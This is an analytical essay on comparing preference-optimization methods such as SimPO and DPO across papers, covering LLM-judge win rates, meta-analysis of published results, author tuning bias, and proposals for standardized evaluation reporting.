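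The same applies to a different opponent, starting model or temperature. An error margin on the gap between rows from different papers is therefore meaningful only if their set-ups match or someone has measured how much the difference in set-up shifts the win rate.

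## Combining results across papers

A survey compiler comparing two methods will want to use every paper that tested both, but first has to decide whether the papers' numbers are comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions for a similar comparison in AI red teaming, where testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Papers in that field report attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked, and compare them much as surveys compare win rates.

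### When two rates are comparable

Suppose one attack succeeded on 65 percent of requests and another on 40 percent. Calling the first attack better is a claim about requests that nobody tested. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the rate a paper reports from the underlying quantity it estimates. They consider a comparison meaningful if it meets two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing, and *measurement validity* requires that each reported rate accurately estimates its quantity.

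Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison in which one attack succeeded 89 percent of the time and the other 31 percent. The first attack sampled 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. The second sampled only one. If a model complies with a request 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98 percent. The gap could therefore come largely from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to testing a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate.

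Win rates can be incoherent in the same way. A model with a 20 percent chance of winning on every prompt with one response would win 59 percent of the time if it could submit the best of four independent responses. Changing the opponent or the prompts, or switching from raw to LC win rates, also changes what the win rate measures.

The second condition concerns the judge's mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of prompts on which people would prefer the tested model's response. Let $h$ be the share of those prompts that the judge also counts as wins, and $f$ the share of the other prompts that it wrongly counts as wins. Leaving ties aside, the expected win rate is

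$$W = h\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues derive the same formula for attack success. If $h$ and $f$ are the same for two methods, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by $h - f$. With $h$ at 0.8 and $f$ at 0.1, a true gap of 5 points is reported as 3.5, but the methods are still ranked correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the judge's mistakes depend on the method. Suppose people prefer each of two models on 20 percent of prompts, and $h$ is 0.8 for both. If one model writes in a style that raises $f$ from 0.10 to 0.15, its win rate will be 28 percent and the other's 24. This false 4-point lead, which appears even with the same judge for both models, is about as large as SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama 3.

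The conditions also apply to win rates, but here $p$ depends on who is asked. Experts can in principle settle whether a response breaks a company's policy, whereas people often disagree about which of two summaries is better. A survey can avoid this difficulty by claiming only that GPT-4 Turbo prefers one model's responses. The judge's verdict is then the thing being measured, so only coherence matters. Most surveys are meant to show that a method is better, which requires both conditions.

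### Eleven comparisons of SimPO with DPO

SimPO and DPO are a good test case because several groups have trained both. The SimPO paper compared them on AlpacaEval 2, as did *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and Qu and colleagues. AlphaDPO is a variant of SimPO that adjusts the target margin for each pair of responses. The table gives LC win rates, and its last column gives the difference in raw win rate. "ArmoRM" marks the runs in which that reward model chose the preferred responses.

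| Source | Starting model | DPO, LC | SimPO, LC | SimPO minus DPO, LC | SimPO minus DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO paper | Mistral-7B, Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | +6.4 | +8.3 |
| SimPO paper | Mistral-7B, Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | +5.3 | +9.9 |
| SimPO paper | Llama-3-8B, Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | +3.8 | +4.8 |
| SimPO paper | Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | +4.4 | +2.6 |
| SimPO paper | Llama-3-8B, Instruct, ArmoRM | 48.2 | 53.7 | +5.5 | 0.0 |
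| AlphaDPO paper | Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 40.2 | 43.8 | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| AlphaDPO paper | Mistral-7B, Instruct | 20.3 | 30.2 | +9.9 | +14.2 |
| AlphaDPO paper | Llama-3-8B, Instruct, ArmoRM | 51.9 | 55.6 | +3.7 | −1.2 |
| AlphaDPO paper | Gemma-2-9B, Instruct, ArmoRM | 70.4 | 72.4 | +2.0 | −1.9 |
| LSC-DPO paper | Llama-3-8B, Base | 19.2 | 19.7 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| LSC-DPO paper | Qwen3-8B, Base | 17.2 | 16.8 | −0.4 | −2.2 |

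None of the later results appear to be copied from the SimPO paper. Wu and colleagues say they reimplemented SimPO because updates to two of the starting models had made the original results unusable. Their SimPO score on Gemma, 72.4, matches the SimPO paper's, but this is probably a coincidence, because their Arena-Hard score for that model is 57.8 and the SimPO paper's is 59.1. The Llama scores from Qu and colleagues all differ from those in the SimPO paper, and their Qwen3 scores can't have come from it because it was published before Qwen3 existed.

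The eleven comparisons still have a lot in common. They all use the same 805 prompts, and Wu and colleagues used preference data and decoding settings from the SimPO team. Combining the comparisons also assumes that all three groups used AlpacaEval 2's default judge. Qu and colleagues don't name their judge, but they report following the benchmark's official settings, which suggests they used the default.

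### One mixed column

The weakest way to combine papers is to put all their scores in one column and read off the differences. Mistral-7B-Instruct is about as favourable a case for this as a compiler will find, because the SimPO and AlphaDPO papers used the same chat model and decoding settings. SimPO leads DPO by 5.3 points in one paper and 9.9 in the other. But a column that took DPO's score from the SimPO paper and SimPO's score from the AlphaDPO paper would show a lead of 3.4 points, and the opposite selection would show 11.8.

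Mixing results from different starting models is much worse. In the table by Raheja and Pochhi, SimPO's LC win rates on Llama and Gemma differ by 40.9 points, while the six trained Llama models are within 7.9 points of one another.

### Counting wins

Vote counting compares the methods within each paper and then counts how often each one wins. By LC win rate, SimPO wins ten of the eleven comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1 percent of the time. By raw win rate, SimPO wins six, loses four and ties one, so the conclusion depends on the choice of metric.

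Vote counting also ignores the size of each lead. SimPO's 0.5 points on Llama count as much as its 9.9 on Mistral.

Some reviewers count only the statistically significant wins, which can hide a real difference. Suppose one method is truly 3 points better and each paper has the unpaired margin of 4.2 points. Only about 29 percent of papers would show a significant lead. A reviewer surveying ten such papers would typically count seven with "no significant difference" and conclude that the methods are equal. Adding more papers with the same margin would not help, because the proportion would stay the same.

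### Averaging the differences

Averaging the within-paper differences takes their sizes into account. Across the eleven comparisons, SimPO's average lead is 4.1 points, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If the comparisons were independent, the 95 percent interval for the average would be 2.2 to 6.0 points.

That interval is too narrow, because results from the same paper tend to be similar. SimPO's average lead is 5.1 points in its own paper, 4.8 in the AlphaDPO paper and almost zero in the LSC-DPO paper. Treating each paper as one observation gives an average of 3.3 points and an interval from −3.7 to 10.3. Three papers are too few to estimate SimPO's lead in a typical paper with much precision.

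Chance could account for much of the variation between comparisons, but probably not all of it. If SimPO's true lead were the same in every comparison, chance would still make the measured leads vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points by the unpaired error formula. The actual variation due to chance should be smaller, since both models in each comparison answered the same prompts.

SimPO's largest lead over DPO, on Mistral-7B-Instruct, is due more to a low DPO score than to a high SimPO score. Wu and colleagues' SimPO score was 1.9 points below the one in the SimPO paper, but their DPO score was 6.5 points below that paper's. Their DPO model gained only 1.3 points over its starting model, compared with 9.7 in the SimPO paper. Their R-DPO and KTO scores were also 5 to 6 points lower than in the SimPO paper, so one unlucky DPO run probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

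The smallest lead on Llama is harder to interpret. Qu and colleagues used the same training recipe as the SimPO paper, but their DPO model scored 1.0 point higher and their SimPO model 2.3 points lower, which cut SimPO's lead from 3.8 points to 0.5. The unpaired margin on the difference between those two leads is 5.5 points, so the 3.3-point drop could easily be chance.

The average of 4.1 points describes eleven set-ups that happened to be popular, six of which use Llama 3. It doesn't predict the result a practitioner would get on another model. If a twelfth comparison resembled these eleven, its result would have a 95 percent chance of falling between about −2.5 and 10.7 points.

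A fairer summary would be that SimPO usually had the higher length-controlled (LC) win rate, mostly by 2 to 6 points, but no consistent lead in raw win rate.

Averaging over more papers would reduce the error from training runs, response sampling and the judge, but not the error from the choice of prompts, because every paper uses the same 805.

### Indirect comparison

Often no paper has tested the two methods that a survey wants to compare. Medical researchers have the same problem when two drugs have each been through trials against a placebo but never against each other. Their standard solution, often called the Bucher method, subtracts one difference from the other. If $d_{AC}$ is method A's lead over a shared comparator C, and $d_{BC}$ is method B's lead over C, then

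$$d_{AB} = d_{AC} - d_{BC}, \qquad \text{SE}(d_{AB}) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(d_{AC})^2 + \text{SE}(d_{BC})^2}.$$

An indirect comparison includes the errors of both comparisons it combines. If each has the unpaired margin of 4.2 points, the indirect comparison has a margin of $\sqrt{4.2^2 + 4.2^2}$, or about 6 points. Each paper would need twice as many prompts to bring that margin back to 4.2.

The method assumes that the studies are similar in every factor that changes the size of the effect. Medical statisticians call this assumption transitivity, which is unrelated to whether a judge's preferences are transitive. For example, if a drug works better in younger patients, and one trial enrolled mostly young people while the other enrolled mostly old people, the indirect comparison would mix up the effect of the drugs with the effect of age. A factor that shifts every score in a paper by the same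 amount doesn't matter, because it cancels in the subtraction. In preference optimization, the starting model, the data and the tuning can all change one method's lead over another, so they all have to be similar across papers.

AlphaDPO and LSC-DPO, for example, can be compared through either DPO or SimPO, because both papers include both methods. On Llama-3-8B, Qu and colleagues found that LSC-DPO led DPO by 3.5 points and SimPO by 3.0. The table subtracts these figures from AlphaDPO's leads over the same methods in each of its four set-ups.

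| AlphaDPO's starting model | AlphaDPO minus DPO | AlphaDPO minus SimPO | AlphaDPO minus LSC-DPO, through DPO | AlphaDPO minus LSC-DPO, through SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | +6.4 | +2.8 | +2.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | +12.0 | +2.1 | +8.5 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct, ArmoRM | +6.8 | +3.1 | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Instruct, ArmoRM | +3.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

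With DPO as the shared baseline, AlphaDPO appears to be as much as 8.5 points better than LSC-DPO. With SimPO as the baseline, the two look about equal, or LSC-DPO looks slightly better. The estimates disagree because SimPO's lead over DPO differs between the papers. On Mistral, the two estimates are 9.4 points apart, well beyond the 5.7 points that random error would explain, so the assumption fails there. In the other rows, random error could account for the disagreement.

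The size of a lead also depends on the scale. In the first row, AlphaDPO leads LSC-DPO by 2.9 percentage points when they are compared through DPO. On the log-odds scale the lead is 0.05, or only about one percentage point at these win rates.

*Network meta-analysis* extends the same idea to many methods and papers. It uses all the within-paper differences together to estimate each method's average lead over a common comparator, such as DPO. When papers compare two methods both directly and through a third, the analyst can check whether the direct and indirect estimates agree. A common version allows the true difference to vary from paper to paper.

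This is the strongest way to combine published results, because it uses all the comparisons without subtracting raw scores from different papers. But a bad result for the common comparator affects every method linked through it. In the SimPO paper, DPO beats IPO, CPO and ORPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct by 6.5, 3.0 and 2.3 points. In the AlphaDPO paper, where DPO scored poorly, it loses to them by 2.0, 5.9 and 3.7. The analysis has to treat the three losses as related because they all depend on the same DPO score. Standard methods for trials with several treatments can do this, but they can't detect whether DPO was trained badly.

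An analyst could also try to adjust for the starting model and the data, but that would take many more than three papers, with enough overlap to separate their effects. Training AlphaDPO and LSC-DPO from the same starting model would be easier and more convincing. Qu and colleagues report that each LSC-DPO run on UltraFeedback took less than two hours on four H200 GPUs.

### Biases that pooling keeps

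Averaging results across papers reduces errors that go in different directions, but not an error that favours the same side in every paper. Authors have an obvious reason to work harder on their own method than on its rivals, which could produce such an error. In all ten set-ups in the three papers' main results, the authors' own method has the highest LC win rate. This is partly selection, because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses.

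Tuning probably contributes as well. Not counting the learning rate, Wu and colleagues list 24 combinations of settings for AlphaDPO, 24 for SimPO and three for DPO. Their search for AlphaDPO may have been wider than that, because the final values of its basic margin in the four set-ups (0.15, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4) are not among the values they list as tried (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5).

Qu and colleagues show how much choosing settings separately for each model can raise a method's score. They tested eight values of the target that LSC-DPO tries to maintain during training, and scored each on AlpacaEval 2. The best value was 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen. If these two values had been swapped, LSC-DPO's lead over DPO would have fallen from 3.5 to 1.7 points on Llama and from 4.9 to 1.7 on Qwen. LSC-DPO would also have scored below ε-DPO on Qwen. Some of the original lead may be luck, since each score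 has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points and the lead is based on the highest of the eight scores for each model.

If every paper overstates its own method's win rate by 2 points, the average of a hundred such papers will still be 2 points too high. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned all their methods equally and found none that clearly beat DPO.

A comparison of two methods is a better source when it comes from a paper that introduced neither. SimPO leads DPO by an average of 3.2 points in the six comparisons from the AlphaDPO and LSC-DPO papers, compared with 5.1 in the SimPO paper. These comparisons are not entirely neutral either, because AlphaDPO builds on SimPO and LSC-DPO builds on DPO. SimPO did much better in the AlphaDPO paper than in the LSC-DPO paper.

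An indirect comparison subtracts one new method's lead over DPO from another's. If each paper's bias toward its own method inflates that lead by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the bias, whereas a direct comparison in either paper would keep it. But nobody knows whether the amounts are equal, and the indirect comparison has a larger margin of error.

Pooling copied baselines causes a different problem, because it counts one measurement several times. SimPO leads DPO by 6.4 points on the Mistral base model, with a margin of error of about 3.8 points. If ten papers copied both scores and a survey pooled them as ten studies, the margin of error would shrink to 1.2 points even though no one had trained or judged another model.

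Someone compiling results can prevent the double counting by grouping those that depend on the same original measurement. The higher score from Zhou and colleagues suggests that the copied DPO score may be too low. If it is, only a new DPO run would correct it.

### The case for cross-paper tables

Raheja and Pochhi wrote their survey for practitioners facing a "bewildering" number of methods. Such readers can use a table to see which methods exist, which models people have tried them on, roughly what scores to expect and which papers to read next. Most survey readers aren't trying to find out whether SimPO beats DPO by two points or four, so a table can help them even if many of its numbers are off by several points. Without a table, newcomers would probably make the same comparisons themselves, with less information about the set-ups.

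Measuring everything again also takes a lot of compute. The SimPO paper lists 61 combinations of settings across nine methods, along with four learning rates. Trying each combination at each learning rate would take 244 training runs for one starting model. At two hours per run on four H200 GPUs, that is about 20 days, not counting repeated seeds or judging. Few survey authors could do this for several models. Compute is much less of an obstacle when only one pair of methods is in dispute, since two runs at published settings would take an afternoon.

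The best argument for these tables is that a large gap can still reflect a real difference between methods despite many mismatches between papers. One way to judge what counts as large is to see how much a score changes when another group repeats the experiment. The AlphaDPO and LSC-DPO papers repeat 29 results for trained models from the SimPO paper, with nominally the same starting model and data. The root-mean-square difference in LC win rate is 3.6 points, and the largest is 7.3. Two equally good methods in different papers could therefore easily score 7 points apart.

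Other mismatches need a wider allowance. The table adds 7 points to some of the largest shifts described in earlier sections. The table is only a rough guide, because the shifts come from a few experiments and may be larger elsewhere.

| What differs besides the research group | Shift in an earlier experiment | Gap that would count as large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | None | More than 7 points |
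| Judge | About 4 points | More than 11 points |
| Reward model that labelled the data | About 10 points | More than 17 points |
| One method poorly tuned | About 10 points | More than 17 points |
| Fine-tuned base model or chat model, same family | About 23 points | More than 30 points |
| Opponent, or a starting model from another family | 40 points or more | No gap is safe |

By this standard, SimPO's lead over DPO is not large. It exceeds 7 points in only one of the eleven comparisons, the one with the weak DPO result. SimPO's improvement over its starting model is large in all eleven, from 8.3 to 31.6 points.

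Some differences between methods are also large. On Llama 3, DPO beats ORPO in all six comparisons in the three papers, by 6.0 to 15.4 points. Within each Llama set-up, DPO stays ahead even when the two scores come from different papers, so a column that mixed papers would still rank the two methods correctly. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, however, DPO leads ORPO by 2.3 points in the SimPO paper and trails it by 3.7 in the AlphaDPO paper.

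## Reporting results so that others can compare them

Comparisons across papers need allowances of 7 to 30 points because readers usually can't tell how two set-ups differed, or can't correct for the difference. Researchers writing primary papers could remove much of this problem with little effort by reporting about a dozen facts for each win rate and publishing the responses that the judge scored.

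### A record for each win rate

The table lists what a paper should record. The last column gives these details for Yorke's default set-up, in which GPT-4.1 compared stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini.

| Field | What to record | Yorke's default set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Dated model name, full prompt, temperature, reasoning budget, and the rules for ties and unreadable verdicts | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 at temperature zero, with the instructions and parsing rule in appendices |
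| Date | Day of the judge run | October 2026, all runs on one day. **Missing:** which day |
| Reference outputs | The model that wrote them and the file that holds them | o3-mini's answers, as stored with the benchmark |
| Benchmark release | Code commit and dataset revision | Commit 196f6b8, dataset revision 15f3746 |
| Starting checkpoint | Exact files, and their own win rate | Does not apply |
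| Training data | Prompts, source of the responses, and who or what labelled them | Does not apply |
| Tuning budget | Settings tried for each method, baselines included, and the data used to choose among them | Does not apply |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, sampling rule, length cap, chat template and system prompt | Yorke reused stored answers, so the settings have to come from Arena-Hard |
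| Response length | Average for the tested model and for the reference outputs | **Missing for October:** Yorke compared lengths only in the May runs |
| Error margin | Size, what it covers, and the number of training and judge runs | 95 percent intervals over prompts, from three judge runs |
| Copied results | Every number the authors did not measure, with its origin | Arena-Hard's published judgments of 27 other models |
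| Files | Responses, verdicts and raw judge outputs | Code and raw judge outputs for every run |

Yorke documents the judging unusually well, with only small gaps. Yorke gives only the month of each run, which matters little when the judge's name contains a date. It matters more for the May runs, which used the undated name. OpenAI could have changed the model behind that name before Yorke repeated the default set-up in August, so the disagreement between those two runs may reflect an update as well as random variation.

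The training fields don't apply to Yorke's tests, which used commercial products, but Meng and colleagues show in the SimPO paper that authors can fill them in. Authors should also give the exact revision of the starting model's files, since Wu and colleagues had to reimplement SimPO after two starting models were updated.

Missing fields matter most when a result is surprising. Qu and colleagues don't report the decoding settings or the chat template, so a reader can't tell whether their SFT model's high Arena-Hard score came from the new judge or from a change in the answers.

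### Publishing the responses

A complete record lets a survey author decide whether two win rates are comparable, and having the responses often lets the author make them comparable. If every paper in a survey has released its answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, one judge can compare them all with the same reference outputs and scoring rule. This removes three of the largest sources of mismatch, so the responses are the most useful thing a paper can publish.

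A file of 805 answers, at 2,000 characters each, takes up only about 1.6 megabytes. Scoring the answers again is cheap. Suppose a survey covers nine models and judges every answer in both orders, which takes 14,490 comparisons, and each comparison uses 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a mid-priced model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, all the comparisons would cost about $200.

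Re-scoring can't change how the authors trained their models or generated the answers, so those mismatches remain.

Released model weights are also useful, especially when a new version of a benchmark changes the prompts. But they don't replace the original answers, as Batzner and colleagues found when they reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public evaluation suite. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text that scored low but above zero. On another test, the same recipe selected different questions because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. Without the stored answers, both cases would have looked like unexplained differences in score.

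Papers should also publish the judge's verdict on each prompt, so that a survey author can apply one scoring rule to every paper and calculate paired error margins. With the judge's raw outputs, the survey author can also check the program that extracted the verdicts. Neither the verdicts nor the raw outputs help if the survey needs a different judge, so authors who release only one file should release the models' responses.

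### Choosing a judge that will last

A judge with open weights can't be withdrawn once people have copies, whereas a commercial judge can disappear even during a study. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform retired the older one first. Results from open-weight judges may also be easier to repeat. Yorke cites a 2024 study in which Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found no variation between runs of locally hosted open-weight judges at temperature zero.

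The main argument for a commercial judge is accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang tested Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, alongside stronger judges that they used through online services.

| Test of the judge | Qwen3-32B | Most accurate judge tested |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately tricky pairs) | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Sample from Chatbot Arena | 68.8% | 74.2% |

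The gap is 22 points on the tricky pairs but only 5 on ordinary chat comparisons, which are closer to AlpacaEval's prompts. It isn't strictly between open and commercial models, because some much larger models also have open weights. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used one of these, DeepSeek-V3, as a judge.

A strong open-weight judge is the better choice for a survey's main column, because later authors can use the same judge to add rows. The survey has to name the exact weights and the software that ran them, since the same weights can give different results on different software. A commercial judge from another model family can score the same responses as a check.

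Ayyagari's results show why the second judge should come from another model family. Ayyagari chose 15 pairs of models in which one seemed likely to beat the other, for example because it was newer or larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of these orderings in all ten runs, but only 8 held for every judge that tested them. In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above a Qwen model, while all three Claude judges ranked the Qwen model higher. Ayyagari suggests that Gemini may have favoured its own answers. The same risk arises if a Qwen judge scores models trained from Qwen.

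### Three proposals for reporting judge results

Ayyagari proposes running the judge at least five times, with caching turned off, for any published leaderboard entry. Authors would report how many verdicts changed between runs and publish the score for every prompt in every run. They would also disclose which neighbouring ranks the data can't separate.

The test for a tie is the paired bootstrap from Ayyagari's own experiment. Two models count as tied if the higher-ranked one stays ahead in fewer than 97.5 percent of draws, the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. If a method beat DPO in 93 percent of draws, the paper would report that figure and call the result a tie.

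For surveys, the published scores are the most valuable part of this proposal. The reruns help less, because most of the uncertainty in comparing rows with similar win rates comes from the limited number of prompts. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a model's chance of winning on any single prompt. If a model loses all five, its true chance could still be as high as about 45 percent.

For the choice of judge set-up, Yorke proposes that authors pick a few plausible alternatives before seeing any results, run them alongside the main set-up, and repeat each one unchanged. For every alternative, they would report the change in the overall score and the share of prompts whose outcome changed, next to the same two figures for the repeat. Choosing in advance matters because an author could otherwise try ten judges and report the three that agree. Yorke intended this mainly for evaluations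 that rely on individual verdicts, for example as training labels. For a table of win rates, the change in the overall score is the relevant figure, and ideally authors would report how much the gap between two methods changes.

Yang, Hou and Yang propose an audit trail for the judging process:

- the number of valid examples, the number with readable verdicts, and the treatment of ties
- how often the program could read the judge's output, and what it did when it couldn't
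- tests of the judge's bias, made by swapping the two answers and by padding one with harmless filler
- for a panel of judges, how strongly their errors are correlated as well as how many judges there were
- for debates between judges, the raw outputs and the verdict after each round
- paired significance tests with a correction for multiple comparisons

The easiest item to overlook is how unreadable outputs were handled. Yang, Hou and Yang could not interpret their own debate experiment because records of this were missing.

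All three proposals concern the judge, so researchers could follow them and still tune their own method over twelve settings and DPO over only three.

### Shared formats for evaluation results

Every Eval Ever comes closest to a common file format for evaluation results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* lists researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich among the project's leaders. It started in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, and contributors can also display their scores on a model's Hugging Face page. By May its database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models.

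Each entry records who produced a result, which model they tested, how they generated the answers and what the score means. An optional second file holds the prompts, answers and scores for individual examples. In version 0.2.0 of the format, which Hugging Face hosts, an entry that describes a language-model judge must include the judge's name and prompt. A converter imports the AlpacaEval leaderboards, including raw and length-controlled win rates and average response length.

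The format does not fully cover win rates in preference optimization. It has no dedicated field for the reference outputs, the training data or the tuning budget, although contributors can put them in a free-form field. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly supports human preference judgments such as those in Chatbot Arena.

Copied baselines can also go undetected. The format records whether a result came from a document or directly from an evaluation run, but a paper's copied DPO score and its own new score both come from a document. The automatic duplicate check compares entries by model, benchmark, metric and evaluator. If ten papers copied one score, contributors could enter it under ten evaluators, and the check might miss the duplicates.

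The larger problem is that the existing fields are often empty. Averaged over the 31 source formats in the database, only 23 percent of entries include the temperature, and the same share include the maximum response length. The project lets contributors leave fields blank because it would otherwise have to reject most existing results.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public website from this database to show which details are missing from each result. They found that 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one detail from a minimal set needed to repeat the test. When more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* covers a larger collection and reports that 78 percent of results had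 missing details, most often the output length or the decoding settings. The 96.5 and 78 percent figures may be based on different lists of details.

The EvalEval Coalition asks contributors to disclose decoding settings, reasoning budget, output length, evaluation software and its version, handling of context, test set and number of attempts. That would be enough for a mathematics test, but a win rate also depends on the judge and the opponent, which the list omits.

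Other projects cover different parts of the problem. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Meta, provides a set of 27 questions about who made an evaluation, what it measures and how it works. A factsheet documents the evaluation method, so it could describe AlpacaEval 2 well but wouldn't show that a particular paper had replaced the judge. OpenEval organises its database by test item and stores the responses with each one, which is closer to what researchers need for re-scoring.

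Government guidance is more general. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A separate NIST publication, introduced in NIST's *New Report*, covers statistical models and uncertainty. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

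### Guidelines for reviews in medicine

Formats for single results don't tell a survey author how to combine them. Medicine has guidelines for that step.

| Guideline | What it requires | Who uses it | What it lacks for win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA 2020 | 27 items, including how the authors searched, which studies they excluded and why, and how they collected the data | Authors of systematic reviews, often because a journal requires it | Any mention of judges, reference outputs or starting models |
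| PRISMA extension for network meta-analysis (2015) | 32 items, including a description of which treatments the studies compared directly and a check that direct and indirect results agree | Authors who compare many treatments at once | A way to handle one weak DPO run that many comparisons share |
| SWiM (2020) | Nine items for reviews that don't pool results statistically, including how the authors grouped the studies and why | Authors whose studies are too different to average | A list of which differences should separate two groups |

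SWiM fits preference optimization surveys best, since most of them list results side by side without averaging. A survey can meet SWiM's central requirement by stating above the table how its rows are grouped. PRISMA's requirements for the search are also useful. For example, a survey that takes its table from nine well-known papers should explain why it chose those nine.

### Rules for the survey table

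The following rules would prevent most misleading comparisons:

- Put rows in the same group only if they share the judge, reference outputs, benchmark release, starting model, training data, decoding settings and type of win rate.
- Start each group with the starting model's score, and print each method's difference from a baseline in the same paper.
- Give every number a provenance code, or state one code for the whole group if all its numbers share it.
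- Leave a cell empty if nobody has measured the result or the source can't be traced.
- Use bold only within a group, and only for a lead that exceeds its error margin. Never mark a winner across groups.

The Llama part of the January 2026 table by Raheja and Pochhi shows the effect. Its numbers have no traceable source, so the rebuilt version uses the numbers in the SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues measured all of these with gpt-4-1106-preview as the judge on both benchmarks and the usual reference outputs. They generated the AlpacaEval 2 answers at temperature 0.9 and the Arena-Hard answers with greedy decoding.

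The first group comes from their Base set-up, with fixed pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Difference from DPO | Approximate 95% margin | Arena-Hard | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.2 | −12.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | −12.6 |
| DPO | 18.2 | | | 15.9 | |
| IPO | 14.4 | −3.8 | 3.6 | 17.8 | +1.9 |
| KTO | 14.2 | −4.0 | 3.6 | 12.5 | −3.4 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | −6.0 | 3.5 | 10.8 | −5.1 |
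| SimPO | 22.0 | +3.8 | 3.9 | 23.4 | +7.5 |
| PPO | | | | | |

The second group comes from their Instruct set-up, with the chat model's own responses, which PairRM had ranked.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Difference from DPO | Approximate 95% margin | Arena-Hard | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | −14.3 | 4.5 | 22.3 | −10.3 |
| DPO | 40.3 | | | 32.6 | |
| IPO | 35.6 | −4.7 | 4.7 | 30.5 | −2.1 |
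| KTO | 33.1 | −7.2 | 4.7 | 26.4 | −6.2 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | −11.8 | 4.6 | 25.8 | −6.8 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | +4.4 | 4.8 | 33.8 | +1.2 |
| PPO | | | | | |

The margins come from the formula for yes-or-no results, which assumes that rows are independent, and they don't include variation between training seeds. Arena-Hard has no margin because the formula doesn't suit its weighted verdicts.

In both groups, ORPO and KTO trail DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by more than the margin. SimPO leads DPO on both benchmarks, but its leads on AlpacaEval 2 are slightly smaller than their margins, so SimPO is not in bold. In the original table, ORPO was ahead of DPO. The PPO rows are empty because Meng and colleagues didn't test PPO.

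A survey adds to the SimPO paper by putting groups of results from other papers beside these. The LSC-DPO paper by Qu and colleagues uses the same recipe as the first group but doesn't name its judge for AlpacaEval 2, so its results need a separate group labeled "judge not stated". In that group, ORPO trails DPO by 12.8 points and SimPO leads DPO by 0.5. Readers can see without comparing raw scores that the papers agree about ORPO but differ on the size of SimPO's lead.

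The two Gemma models also belong in separate groups because their scores come from different papers. WPO's lead of 4.3 points over SimPO can't support a claim about the methods until someone has checked that the training data and tuning were comparable.

### Objections

Cost is a reasonable objection to some of these proposals. Ayyagari calls the cost of extra judge runs negligible compared with that of training a model, but adds that this is less true for small fine-tuning jobs. Preference optimization is often such a job. Training LSC-DPO takes less than two hours on four H200 GPUs, or about $32 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. Judging 805 responses in both orders costs about $22 at the prices above, so five judge runs would cost about $110, more than three times the cost of training.

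An author with a limited budget should therefore train the model again with a new seed before paying for four more judge runs. Training and judging with the new seed costs about $54, while the four judge runs cost $88 and can't be used to measure variation between training runs. Publishing the record and the responses costs almost nothing.

Some details will never be public, because companies don't fully disclose how they trained the chat models that researchers start from, and a provider can change how it runs a judge without changing the model's name. Authors should write "unknown" in those fields. Readers can still use the starting model's own win rate to calculate the gain. Older papers will leave many gaps, and a survey that follows these rules may have to drop half of its rows. Seeing which comparisons are missing may at least prompt someone to run them.

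The hardest objection to answer is that authors will fill in another form carelessly or not at all. Reuel and colleagues point out that checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work teams have already done for other documents, and have not been widely adopted. Jan Batzner, who co-leads Every Eval Ever, is more hopeful. He told IBM Research that "once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift". The share of empty fields in the project's own database doesn't yet support his prediction.

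Automating reporting would help more than another checklist, because evaluation software already has most of the information on judging and decoding when it runs. The converter for Inspect AI, a widely used evaluation tool, can copy the judge's name and prompt into a record in the Every Eval Ever format if the log contains them. Someone could propose a field for reference outputs through the project's public process for changing the format.

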